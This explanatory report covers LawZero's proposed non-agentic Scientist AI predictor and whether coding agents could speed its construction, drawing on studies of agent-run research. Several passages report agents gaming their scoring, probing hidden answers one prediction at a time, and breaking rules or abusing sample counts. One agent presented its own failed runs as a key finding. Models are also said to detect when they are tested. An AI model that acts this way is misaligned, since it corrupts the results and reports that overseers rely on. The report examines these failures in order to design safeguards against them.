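# Using current AI, including coding agents, to speed up the development of safer non-agentic AI

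## The predictor to be built and the agents that could help build it

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It would have no goals of its own and little or no power to act, which makes it a form of non-agentic AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, came up with the design. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it but has yet to show a working version. Much of the remaining work is writing code, processing data and running experiments. AI companies already sell coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. These agents might get Scientist AI built sooner, even though they are agentic AI, the kind Bengio distrusts.

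### Why anyone wants a predictor without goals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, often the approval of people who rate the answers.

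Bengio objects to both stages of training. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that runs a podcast, he argued that a network trained to imitate people picks up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for completing tasks encourages side goals nobody asked for. Companies patch this kind of behaviour as they find it. Bengio conceded that the patches are not certain to fail, but considers even a 1% chance of disaster too high to accept.

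Bengio's example of a non-agentic predictor was a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people will do something stupid with it. Scientist AI would answer any question that can be put in plain language, and its answers would likewise not depend on what people will do with them.

### How Scientist AI would work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026), a theory paper, gives the fullest account of the design. LawZero would train the predictor on much the same raw text as other developers use, but would first rewrite it to separate established facts from things somebody merely said, a step it calls contextualization. The rewritten text would present a computer program's output as a fact and most other text as a communication act, which is a record that someone made a statement, whether or not it is true. If a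 website carries the claim that the Earth is flat, the training data will include the fact that the claim appeared there.

The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Ordinary language models also compute probabilities, but theirs measure how likely one string of words is to follow another, so a popular falsehood can score very highly.

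Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities one should hold after updating a starting belief on all the data. Suppose the starting belief gives a 10% chance that some compound lowers blood pressure. A trial then produces a result that would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule weighs the two ways of getting that result:

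(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31

So the probability should rise from 10% to only about 31%. The Predictor has to approximate the result of this kind of calculation for any statement, using the whole dataset as evidence. In the paper's notation, the target is P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n), where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, P_0 is the starting belief and D_n is the dataset of n records. Nobody can compute this exactly for a realistic dataset, so a neural network has to learn an approximation.

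Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning only that its answers depend on the starting belief, the type of model and the data, and never on what the answers might cause. It can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power, or a bad starting belief.

Honesty includes calibration, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. Claims given a probability of 70% should come true about 70% of the time. You need many forecasts to judge calibration, because a single one is almost no evidence. A dry New Year's Day in 2030 would fit a 0.05 probability of rain, but it would also fit 0.5. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives Montreal's yearly share of rainy days as the chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

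Bengio and colleagues worry most about unwarranted confidence, which they define separately. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the true posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the true posterior is above 10%. They argue that such failures become vanishingly rare as training computation grows. This claim is about the limit, and only experiments can settle how fast a real network would approach it.

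For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the one in question. The Explainer only chooses the statements, and the Predictor assigns each of them a probability. The system can draw several such sets of statements and average the results. For a mathematical conjecture, for example, a good sketch of a proof may justify far more confidence than a direct guess, and the Predictor can judge the sketch step by step. When the data contain somebody's claim, the Explainer must always include the truth of that claim among the candidate explanations. The network must therefore assign a probability to whether the Earth is flat, as well as to whether people will say it is.

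The design also requires consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its predictions bring about in the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. The footballer can forecast a defeat and then throw the game. Similarly, a Predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could earn more by publishing forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

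Consequence invariance applies to the choice between saved versions of a network as well as to the reward. Engineers routinely save many versions during training and keep the one that does best. Under this rule, they may choose a version by how well it fits the fixed dataset, but not by how its forecasts turned out after release. Even a careful team could break the rule without noticing. The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers; the rule only stops training from favouring one outcome over another.

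The system also has a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action or answer will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is above a threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before answering, the system estimates the probability of harm if it releases that number and if it withholds it. Releasing it carries a 30% chance of harm, so the user gets a "no prediction" symbol instead. The theory paper compares the two probabilities as odds. If withholding the number left a 1% chance of harm, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. The designers decide in advance what multiple they will tolerate.

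The same check can screen the actions of other AI systems, and LawZero wants to use it that way first. A Scientist AI system therefore need not be passive as a whole. Someone could connect the Predictor to an ordinary agent and use the guardrail to block the agent's actions, and Bengio now hopes to build a safe agent out of the Predictor itself. The lack of goals is a property of the Predictor, so any system built around it needs its own safety argument.

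Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its case for accuracy assumes that the network will learn to read factual statements as people intend them, even in fields such as politics where the training data contain hardly any established facts. Bengio and colleagues want experiments on that assumption, on measures of calibration and caution, and on efficient ways to approximate the posterior. The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

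### What a coding agent does

A chatbot can suggest code, but a coding agent can also run it, read the error message, change the code and try again, perhaps for hours. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Tasks* (Shahandeh, 2026), a conference talk about medical imaging research, describes the basic research set-up. The agent is given a model, a measure of error and permission to change the code, and it can then run experiments in search of changes that reduce the error. Scientists also use coding agents for more routine work. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (OpenAI, 2026) covers researchers in genomics and other fields who use them to modernize old research software, much of it written by small academic teams with little engineering experience.

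LawZero is in a similar position, since it too is a small research group with a lot of software to write. But Shahandeh's recipe needs a measure of error that captures what the researcher wants. Running time is a suitable measure for a program that must run faster, but finding one for a network that must approximate a posterior nobody can compute is part of the research.

### Where the programme stands

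LawZero started with philanthropic funding. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian essay from November 2026, says it launched with $40 million. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported an initial US$30 million and a later grant from the Gates Foundation. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that philanthropy had supplied about US$35 million. These figures are compatible if Be Giant used Canadian dollars. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test the main components.

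Public funding came next and is much larger. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The two governments announced their funding on 16 September. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million and would open a Berlin office and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero's release (2026) gives the amount as "up to" C$300 million, so a budget should treat the figure as a maximum.

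LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, thought it could grow to 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Managers told Patriquin they had several ideas for the eventual product but had not settled on one. The immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, but that date comes from an admiring essay rather than a published roadmap, so it is best read as an ambition.

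### The two planned experiments

Even C$300 million will not pay for a Scientist AI as large as the leading commercial models. Bengio expects that to take billions, and hopes a convincing smaller demonstration will persuade companies or governments to fund it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, before the theory paper came out, Bengio described two kinds of experiment.

One route is to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), on contextualized data and with the Scientist AI objective. LawZero would compare each with an existing open model of the same size, trained on the same data in the usual way, so any difference in honesty or ability should come from the method. These models would be too small to compete with commercial ones. But the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, so this route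 keeps it as long as the training also meets the theory's other conditions.

In the other experiment, LawZero would take an existing large model, preferably one that has been pretrained but not trained with reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it, which means training it further with the new objective and the rewritten data. This is far cheaper than starting over and would produce a much more capable system, but the guarantee would no longer hold, because the network starts with whatever it absorbed from imitating people. Bengio and colleagues specify in the theory paper that a proper Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, and they count fine-tuning experiments only as evidence.

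LawZero hopes to find that the more fine-tuning a model gets, the less it deceives on standard tests, with no loss of ability. Both deception and ability are hard to measure. Bengio said that LawZero's early experiments had run into trouble measuring ability because most open models lose points on public benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores might therefore have nothing to do with the Scientist AI method. One could fine-tune a second copy on ordinary text for just as long and compare the two, though this takes more runs and more computing. Bengio also said that the most advanced models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, so a better deception score from a fine-tuned model is weaker evidence than the same score from a model that never learned to imitate people.

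### Why speed matters, and what LawZero has said about agents

Bengio thinks there is little time. In *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), a BNN Bloomberg interview released on the day of the funding announcement, he said that humanity was losing control of AI and called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

Nobody knows how soon safer AI will be needed, so Bengio wants a plan that yields what the interview calls an "anytime answer". The programme should have something useful to offer whenever the need comes, and something with stronger guarantees if it comes late. The interviewer called the early versions "scrappy", and Bengio accepted that the mathematics probably would not apply to them. They could still work as guardrails on other companies' agents and give more time to build the full system. But Bengio wanted to use the theory to choose which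 shortcuts to take. For instance, keeping reinforcement learning out of the Predictor's training changes little in the code but matters a great deal to the safety argument.

Speed matters more for this plan than for an ordinary research project, because each month saved either brings forward a usable guardrail or leaves time for a version with better guarantees. When asked what LawZero could do in the near future, Bengio said the effort had to accelerate, which would take more research engineers, more researchers and more computing power. He did not mention coding agents, but they could do some of the engineers' work and perhaps some of the researchers'. They cannot supply computing power, and an agent that launches experiments all night will use a lot of it.

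A web search turned up no public statement from LawZero about using coding agents in its own work. LawZero's *Research* page does not mention them, and the acknowledgements in the theory paper name no AI tools. In an interview, the interviewer described a quick first version in which existing language models would label who said what and pick out well-established facts, with some human oversight, and Bengio replied, "that's exactly the plan". So LawZero intends to use current AI to help build its replacement, at least to prepare text. A machine-learning group of 40 people probably doesn't write all its code by hand in 2026, but this is a guess. In the same interview, Bengio also warned against letting potentially deceptive AI systems design their successors.

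Anyone running or funding this work therefore needs to know three things. How much time do coding agents save on these particular tasks, once someone has checked their output? Does relying on agents that may have goals of their own undermine a system valued mainly for having no goals of its own? If the companies building ever more powerful agents can buy the same tools, do they gain more from them than LawZero does?

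## Which research tasks today's agents can do

Building Scientist AI involves tasks as different as cleaning up text files and deciding whether a mathematical assumption is plausible, so it makes sense to assess coding agents task by task, based on how someone would notice a bad result. Agents already make progress on research problems that experts find hard, provided a quick test can catch bad results. They also do a lot of competent work on tasks where only a thoughtful person would notice a problem, but they often overlook what the work is for.

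### How to tell which tasks to hand over

A task is checkable if someone can test its result quickly, cheaply and in a way that is hard to fake. For example, you can check whether a training program has been made faster by running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing their outputs and running times. Deciding whether a network will read factual statements as people intend them is at the other extreme, because nobody has a test for it that can be done in an afternoon.

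This matters so much because agents can keep trying. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem on any one attempt, and makes 200 independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^200 ≈ 0.98

The agent will nearly always solve the problem if it has a reliable test to pick out the attempt that works. Otherwise, somebody has to choose an attempt blindly, and the chance of success is still 2%.

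The test also has to be hard to fool. If it wrongly passes 5% of the bad attempts, then the share of passing attempts that are real solutions is only

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

To raise that share to 95%, the test can pass only about one in a thousand bad attempts. Retrying helps less in practice because agents tend to repeat themselves, so their attempts aren't independent.

An agent is less likely to solve a harder problem on any one attempt, but more attempts can make up for that unless the chance of success is practically zero. This only works if there is a test to show which attempts succeeded. How easily a result can be checked should therefore predict an agent's success better than how hard the problem is. No study has compared the two directly, so this argument relies on comparing separate studies.

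Before handing over a task, someone should write down how the result will be tested, what the test costs to run, and the easiest way to pass it without doing the task properly. If there is no test, it may help to split the task. For example, "Find out whether the fine-tuned model is calibrated" includes writing a program that compares stated probabilities with outcomes. An agent can write that program because a researcher can test it on made-up forecasts whose calibration is known. A person should choose which questions to ask the model, because no program can mark that choice.

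### Agents with a number to improve

Results in the nanoGPT speedrun are about as easy to check as any in machine-learning research. The speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, as efficiently as possible. In one version, contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training) and a few related settings. The winner is the contestant whose model reaches a fixed error on unseen text in the fewest training steps.

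The AI company Prime Intellect had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, work on the nanogpt speedrun for two weeks. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Code got down to 2,930 training steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Staff stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

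Prime Intellect also tried a version in which every idea had to be new, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. In the other runs, they had mostly tuned and combined published methods.

The company followed this up in August with 153 runs across 18 models, this time without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps after almost nine days, so it closed most of the gap:

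(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 0.82

Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These figures are favourable because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

The scoring rules are worth copying. Training results vary with the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, so a useless change can look like an improvement if the seed is lucky. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get an average error below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect estimates the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single run would meet the same threshold by luck about 14% of the time, and an agent that tried 20 useless changes,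 with one run each, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one apparent improvement. The company adopted the strict rules after agents in earlier runs abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

Almost all the models came up with similar ideas. The better ones ran better experiments: they repeated borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an older recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models dropped whole families of methods after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs.

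Agents have also made progress on an open problem in AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes, much as people may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The weak model labels the training data, the strong model learns from those labels, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that it recovers:

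score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the correct labels. The score is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Each training run took under two hours, and the agents could submit unlimited predictions for scoring. The comparison favored the agents, which worked a total of 800 hours, but a small lab can buy 800 agent-hours far more easily than it can hire another researcher.

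The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On programming problems, they were supposed to judge code by learning from the weak model, but they ran the code instead. After Wen and colleagues patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten across hundreds of hours. LawZero would face the same problem if it let agents improve a calibration score by querying a hidden set of outcomes.

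Even the legitimate improvements did not always transfer to other settings. The best method also worked on maths and programming data, but another worked on maths and failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. That method is relevant here because it treats each weak label as an unreliable report about a hidden true answer and calculates a Bayesian posterior for that answer, much as Scientist AI is supposed to treat communication acts. The result shows that a Bayesian method can do well on a small test and then give no clear gain at scale. However, one failed transfer is little evidence about the larger design, and Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted too little information from the base model.

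LawZero's cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing model, resembles work that agents can now do from start to finish. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 15.9 to 67.3 on a set of six tasks. The vendor's finished version scores 66.5. On a matching set of held-out tasks, the agents' model scored 48.2 and the vendor's 47.9. The agents combined known methods, and the work took 104 hours and cost about $12,000. But this approach needs an automatic score for the behaviour the developer wants, and LawZero has no such score for honesty in general.

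A project to build safer non-agentic AI could have agents work on improving scores for particular kinds of dishonesty. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten bad behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced the targeted behaviours significantly while largely preserving general ability. In a further trial, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores. Anthropic warns that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning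 on other tasks.

Agents can still fail when they have a good score to aim at. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best agents achieved only 15% of the technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This result and Prime Intellect's failed search for new ideas are the best evidence against relying on checkability alone. When a problem needs a new method, the chance of success per attempt may be so low that retrying doesn't help much.

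### Agents with a question and no score

Researchers make most of the hard decisions in a research programme before they have a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked one of that paper's authors to grade the result. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

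Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits and a separate computing budget. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

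The agents went wrong after those hypotheses failed. One was studying how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like data receives data unlike what it was built for. It tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent, which was studying the personalities of language models, had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

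Both agents had access to an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The rejections therefore don't establish that AI can recognise bad research before it can do good research.

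Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core research team was also already sceptical that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw much the same failures, except that this agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

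Claude Opus 4.8 did badly here but better on other research tasks. It closed 39% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's August speedrun test, and it powered the agents that reduced deception and sycophancy. The length of the task alone can't explain its poor result here, since it kept improving its speedrun result for three days. The lack of a score is a better explanation, though the need for original ideas probably contributed too.

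Newer models still have this problem. Epoch AI gives models real tasks from its own work, and staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect from employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A lab that chose its agent by benchmark scores alone would have missed this difference. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent grade itself.

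An earlier round in October shows more clearly what goes wrong. It covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. They also say that Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because AI could now do it well enough. Dropping tasks once AI can do them lowers the average score, which then understates how well the models do the whole job.

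Passing a test can also give a misleading impression of an agent's ability. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, wrote one paper that scored above the acceptance threshold of a machine-learning workshop. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the other two submissions fell short, and people had helped select the most promising work along the way. Common faults included incorrect code, experimental errors and invented citations. Peer review is slow and noisy, so it is a poor test for an agent to attempt repeatedly.

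ARIA, a British research funding agency, built a test that falls between the speedrun and a real research question. The test put an AI system called Albert in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature. Albert had three to six instruments in each world, and could choose its own experiments and stop when it judged its theory complete. It got plenty of feedback from the experiments but no score for the theory until it had finished.

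Results in ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) varied a lot by world. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. ARIA kept the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws, so an agent that confidently stated false laws alongside true ones could score as well as one that indicated when it was unsure. This means the test is not much use for judging work on calibration.

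ARIA also compared system setups on the separate problem of mixing 40 simulated compounds into a better material. Letting the system write its own code or remember good strategies between runs brought surprisingly little benefit by itself and sometimes led to long debugging loops. A small lab should probably try a simple agent system before spending months on an elaborate one.

### Failures to plan for

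The most common failure in these studies is settling too early. Agents drop a good idea after one poor run, or commit to a weak one because its first result looks fine. A lab can reduce this by requiring repeated runs before rejecting an idea, and by giving agents different directions to explore. When Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents its own direction, the agents progressed faster and reached higher final scores than when they chose for themselves. Splitting agents into separate teams may also help. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams working in parallel on a small language model found an improvement that a single agent did not propose in 100 attempts.

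Agents also mistake faults in an experiment for real results, as GPT-6 Astra did with its missing answers. This would be a particular problem for LawZero, because an agent could report that a fine-tuned model has become more cautious when a formatting error has stopped it from answering. Someone should read a sample of the raw outputs before accepting any finding, especially one the researchers hoped for.

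Written instructions are a weak safeguard on long jobs. Both agents in the shadow evaluations broke the limit on paper length, which is trivial to check, and ignored rules about how long to explore. Prime Intellect instead enforced its most important rules in software, so the agents could not change the random seeds or the program that accepted a record. Software enforcement is much better for any rule that matters to the safety argument.

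### The programme, task by task

The table applies the test to the main tasks in building Scientist AI. The times are rough and assume small models unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Task | Available check | How fast it returns | What an agent can do now | What a person must keep | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data conversion | Remove the added labels and compare with the original text; compare a sample with labels made by hand | Seconds for the text comparison; days to label a sample | Write the conversion software and suggest labels | The definition of an established fact, and the hand-labelled sample | Judgement |
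| Training code | Software tests and error on unseen data | Minutes to about two hours | Write, debug, run and tune it | The list of changes that are off limits | Evidence: Prime Intellect, Wen and colleagues, Kirgis and colleagues |
| New training objectives | Exact answers on tiny problems; only indirect measures on real data | Minutes on tiny problems; days or weeks on larger models | Code, compare and combine known objectives | The main idea, and whether it fits the safety theory | Evidence for weak invention: Owen and Bye, Prime Intellect; the rest is judgement |
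| Calibration tests | Compare stated probabilities with known outcomes | Seconds for past events; months or years for real forecasts | Write the scoring code, run the tests and plot the results | The choice of questions, and sole access to hidden outcomes | Judgement, with evidence of answer theft from Wen and colleagues |
| Tests of honesty where no answer key exists | Benchmarks for known kinds of deception; consistency between related answers | Minutes to hours | Reduce known bad behaviours and draft new test questions | The decision about what counts as honesty, and a hidden set of tests | Evidence for known behaviours: Chen and colleagues; the rest is judgement |
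| Proofs | Proof-checking software, or an expert reader | Seconds or minutes by software; days or weeks by a reader | Draft proofs, translate them for the software and look for counterexamples | Whether the theorem means what the safety argument needs | Judgement |
| Judging assumptions | Usually none; sometimes an experiment on one part | Weeks to years, or never | List assumptions, raise objections and propose experiments | The verdict | Judgement, with related failures in Kirgis and colleagues and Hong |
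| Large training runs | Error during training; full tests at the end | Minutes for warning signs; weeks for the result | Prepare the run, watch it and diagnose crashes | The decisions to start, stop, spend and release | Judgement, with a warning about scale from Wen and colleagues |

The training code row is the only one with direct evidence for most of its entries. Even there, the person's share of the work is a judgement based on LawZero's theory. An agent told to reduce forecasting errors might break consequence invariance by picking the saved version of the Predictor whose published forecasts were most accurate. To prevent this, the training software should have no access to outcomes from after release.

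Developing new objectives seems more promising as a task for agents if LawZero can supply tiny problems whose exact posteriors can be calculated. Agents could then test many variants in a day, much as they do in the speedrun, although a person would probably still have to come up with the main idea. Agents can already help with Bayesian models of this kind. An objective that works on tiny problems might still fail on ordinary text.

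A subtler risk with the honesty tests is uneven tuning. If agents spend a month improving a Scientist AI model on deception benchmarks but don't tune the ordinary model LawZero compares it with, the difference in scores will mostly reflect that month of work. Both models should get the same amount of tuning, and the final comparison should use tests that no agent has seen.

Agents lose almost all the advantage of retrying when training runs are large. The experiments in *AutoScientists* took five minutes each on one chip, so a single chip could run up to 288 a day. A run that takes three weeks and a large part of the budget allows only one attempt, and a mistake in the data or the objective may not show until the end. Agents can test the run many times at a smaller scale and catch most ordinary bugs, but a researcher still has to decide whether the small-scale results justify the full run.

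## Preparing the training data with language models

LawZero has to contextualize ordinary text before training a Predictor on it, and even the small planned models will need far more contextualized text than people could write by hand. Language models are well suited to this work because most of it is careful reading. However, even if a model labels more than 99% of statements correctly, a fifth of the statements it labels as facts can still be wrong. It can also pass on traits to a Predictor trained on the text it writes, even when nobody can detect those traits by reading the text.

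### What happens to a document

Bengio and colleagues' rules allow only direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as factual records. Any other text is treated as a communication act, with a note of who said it, where and when.

Take an invented paragraph from a local newspaper, published on Wednesday 14 May 2025:

> The Arden reached 4.2 metres at Mill Street on Tuesday. Town engineer Ana Roy said a blocked culvert may have made the flooding worse. Residents should boil their water until Friday.

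| Original | Record | Claim for the Predictor to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The Arden reached 4.2 metres | The *Arden Courier* stated on 14 May 2025 that the River Arden reached 4.2 metres at Mill Street on 13 May 2025 | The river reached 4.2 metres there that day |
| Ana Roy on the culvert | The *Courier* stated on 14 May 2025 that Ana Roy, the town engineer, said a blocked culvert may have made the flooding worse | Roy said this; a blocked culvert made the flooding worse |
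| What a mess! | The *Courier* printed the words "What a mess!" on 14 May 2025 | None |
| Residents should boil their water | The *Courier* told residents on 14 May 2025 to boil their water until 16 May | None in the sentence itself |

The article produces no factual records, although its first sentence is probably true. The Predictor still learns about the flood from the article, because training makes it assign a probability to each claim in the last column. If the team also has the river gauge's data file, it can add a factual record that the gauge read 4.2 metres at 3 p.m. on 13 May.

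The labeller can go wrong in many small ways. It has to work out which Tuesday the article means and keep Roy's "may". The theory treats every record as true, so dropping the "may" and writing "Roy said a blocked culvert caused the flooding" would create a false record, even with the correct label. The theory also doesn't allow a cause to come after its effect, so if the labeller misdated the flood to 20 May, a repair on 15 May could wrongly become a possible cause.

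The published examples also leave unclear what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a factual record, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a single measurement, a program output or a proof, and the theory paper elsewhere classes scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them. A stricter pipeline would enter the health records of smokers and non-smokers as facts and let the Predictor judge the effect of smoking. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even scientific observations might need their own syntax, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. Recording "the gauge read 4.2 metres" is therefore safer than recording "the river reached 4.2 metres".

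Someone has to settle such questions before labelling starts. The theory paper doesn't give a finished algorithm, and LawZero's research page has no software for this work, so another group that wanted to try the method would have to build its own pipeline.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

A language model could read every statement and decide whether to present it as a fact or as a communication act. The quick first version that Bengio endorsed in the 80,000 Hours interview would work roughly this way, with models picking out statements that 99.9% of people would accept. Alternatively, engineers could decide source by source and use the model only to rewrite the text. Bengio described this second approach in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk published in November 2025. Proven theorems would be entered as facts, and tweets and even the claims in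 scientific papers as communication acts.

The trouble with the first option is that established facts are rare in ordinary text. Suppose that 2% of a million statements are established facts. The labeller finds 95% of them, and mislabels 0.5% of the rest as facts:

- Correctly marked as fact: 0.95 × 20,000 = 19,000
- Wrongly marked as fact: 0.005 × 980,000 = 4,900
- Share of marked facts that are wrong: 4,900 / (19,000 + 4,900) ≈ 0.205

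So about 20% of the statements marked as fact are wrong, even though the labeller is right about 99.4% of all statements. The rates are made up, but something similar will happen whenever facts are rare. To get that 20% down to 1%, the labeller could mislabel only about one in 5,000 of the statements that aren't facts.

A statement is "wrong" here if nobody has established it, and many such statements will happen to be true. If three quarters of them are, only about 5% of the statements marked as facts are false. But the labeller will tend to mark plausible statements as facts, including the popular misconceptions that contextualization is supposed to keep out.

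Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors probably wouldn't make much difference. In his account, the verified facts serve mainly to teach the network the form of a factual statement, which people can later use to ask about other subjects, so the choice of facts matters less. Verified facts are also easy to get from proofs in Lean (a language in which software can check each step) and especially from running computer programs.

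This argument works well for the dataset as a whole. If the team adds a million program outputs to the example above, the share of wrong facts drops from 20% to about 0.5%. However, program outputs add no facts about politics. If 100,000 of the statements are about politics and only 100 of those are established facts, the same labeller would find 95 of them and wrongly add about 500 others, so about 84% of the "facts" about politics would be wrong. The Predictor would then learn factual syntax from mostly bad examples in politics, where people badly want honest answers, even though its examples in mathematics would be sound.

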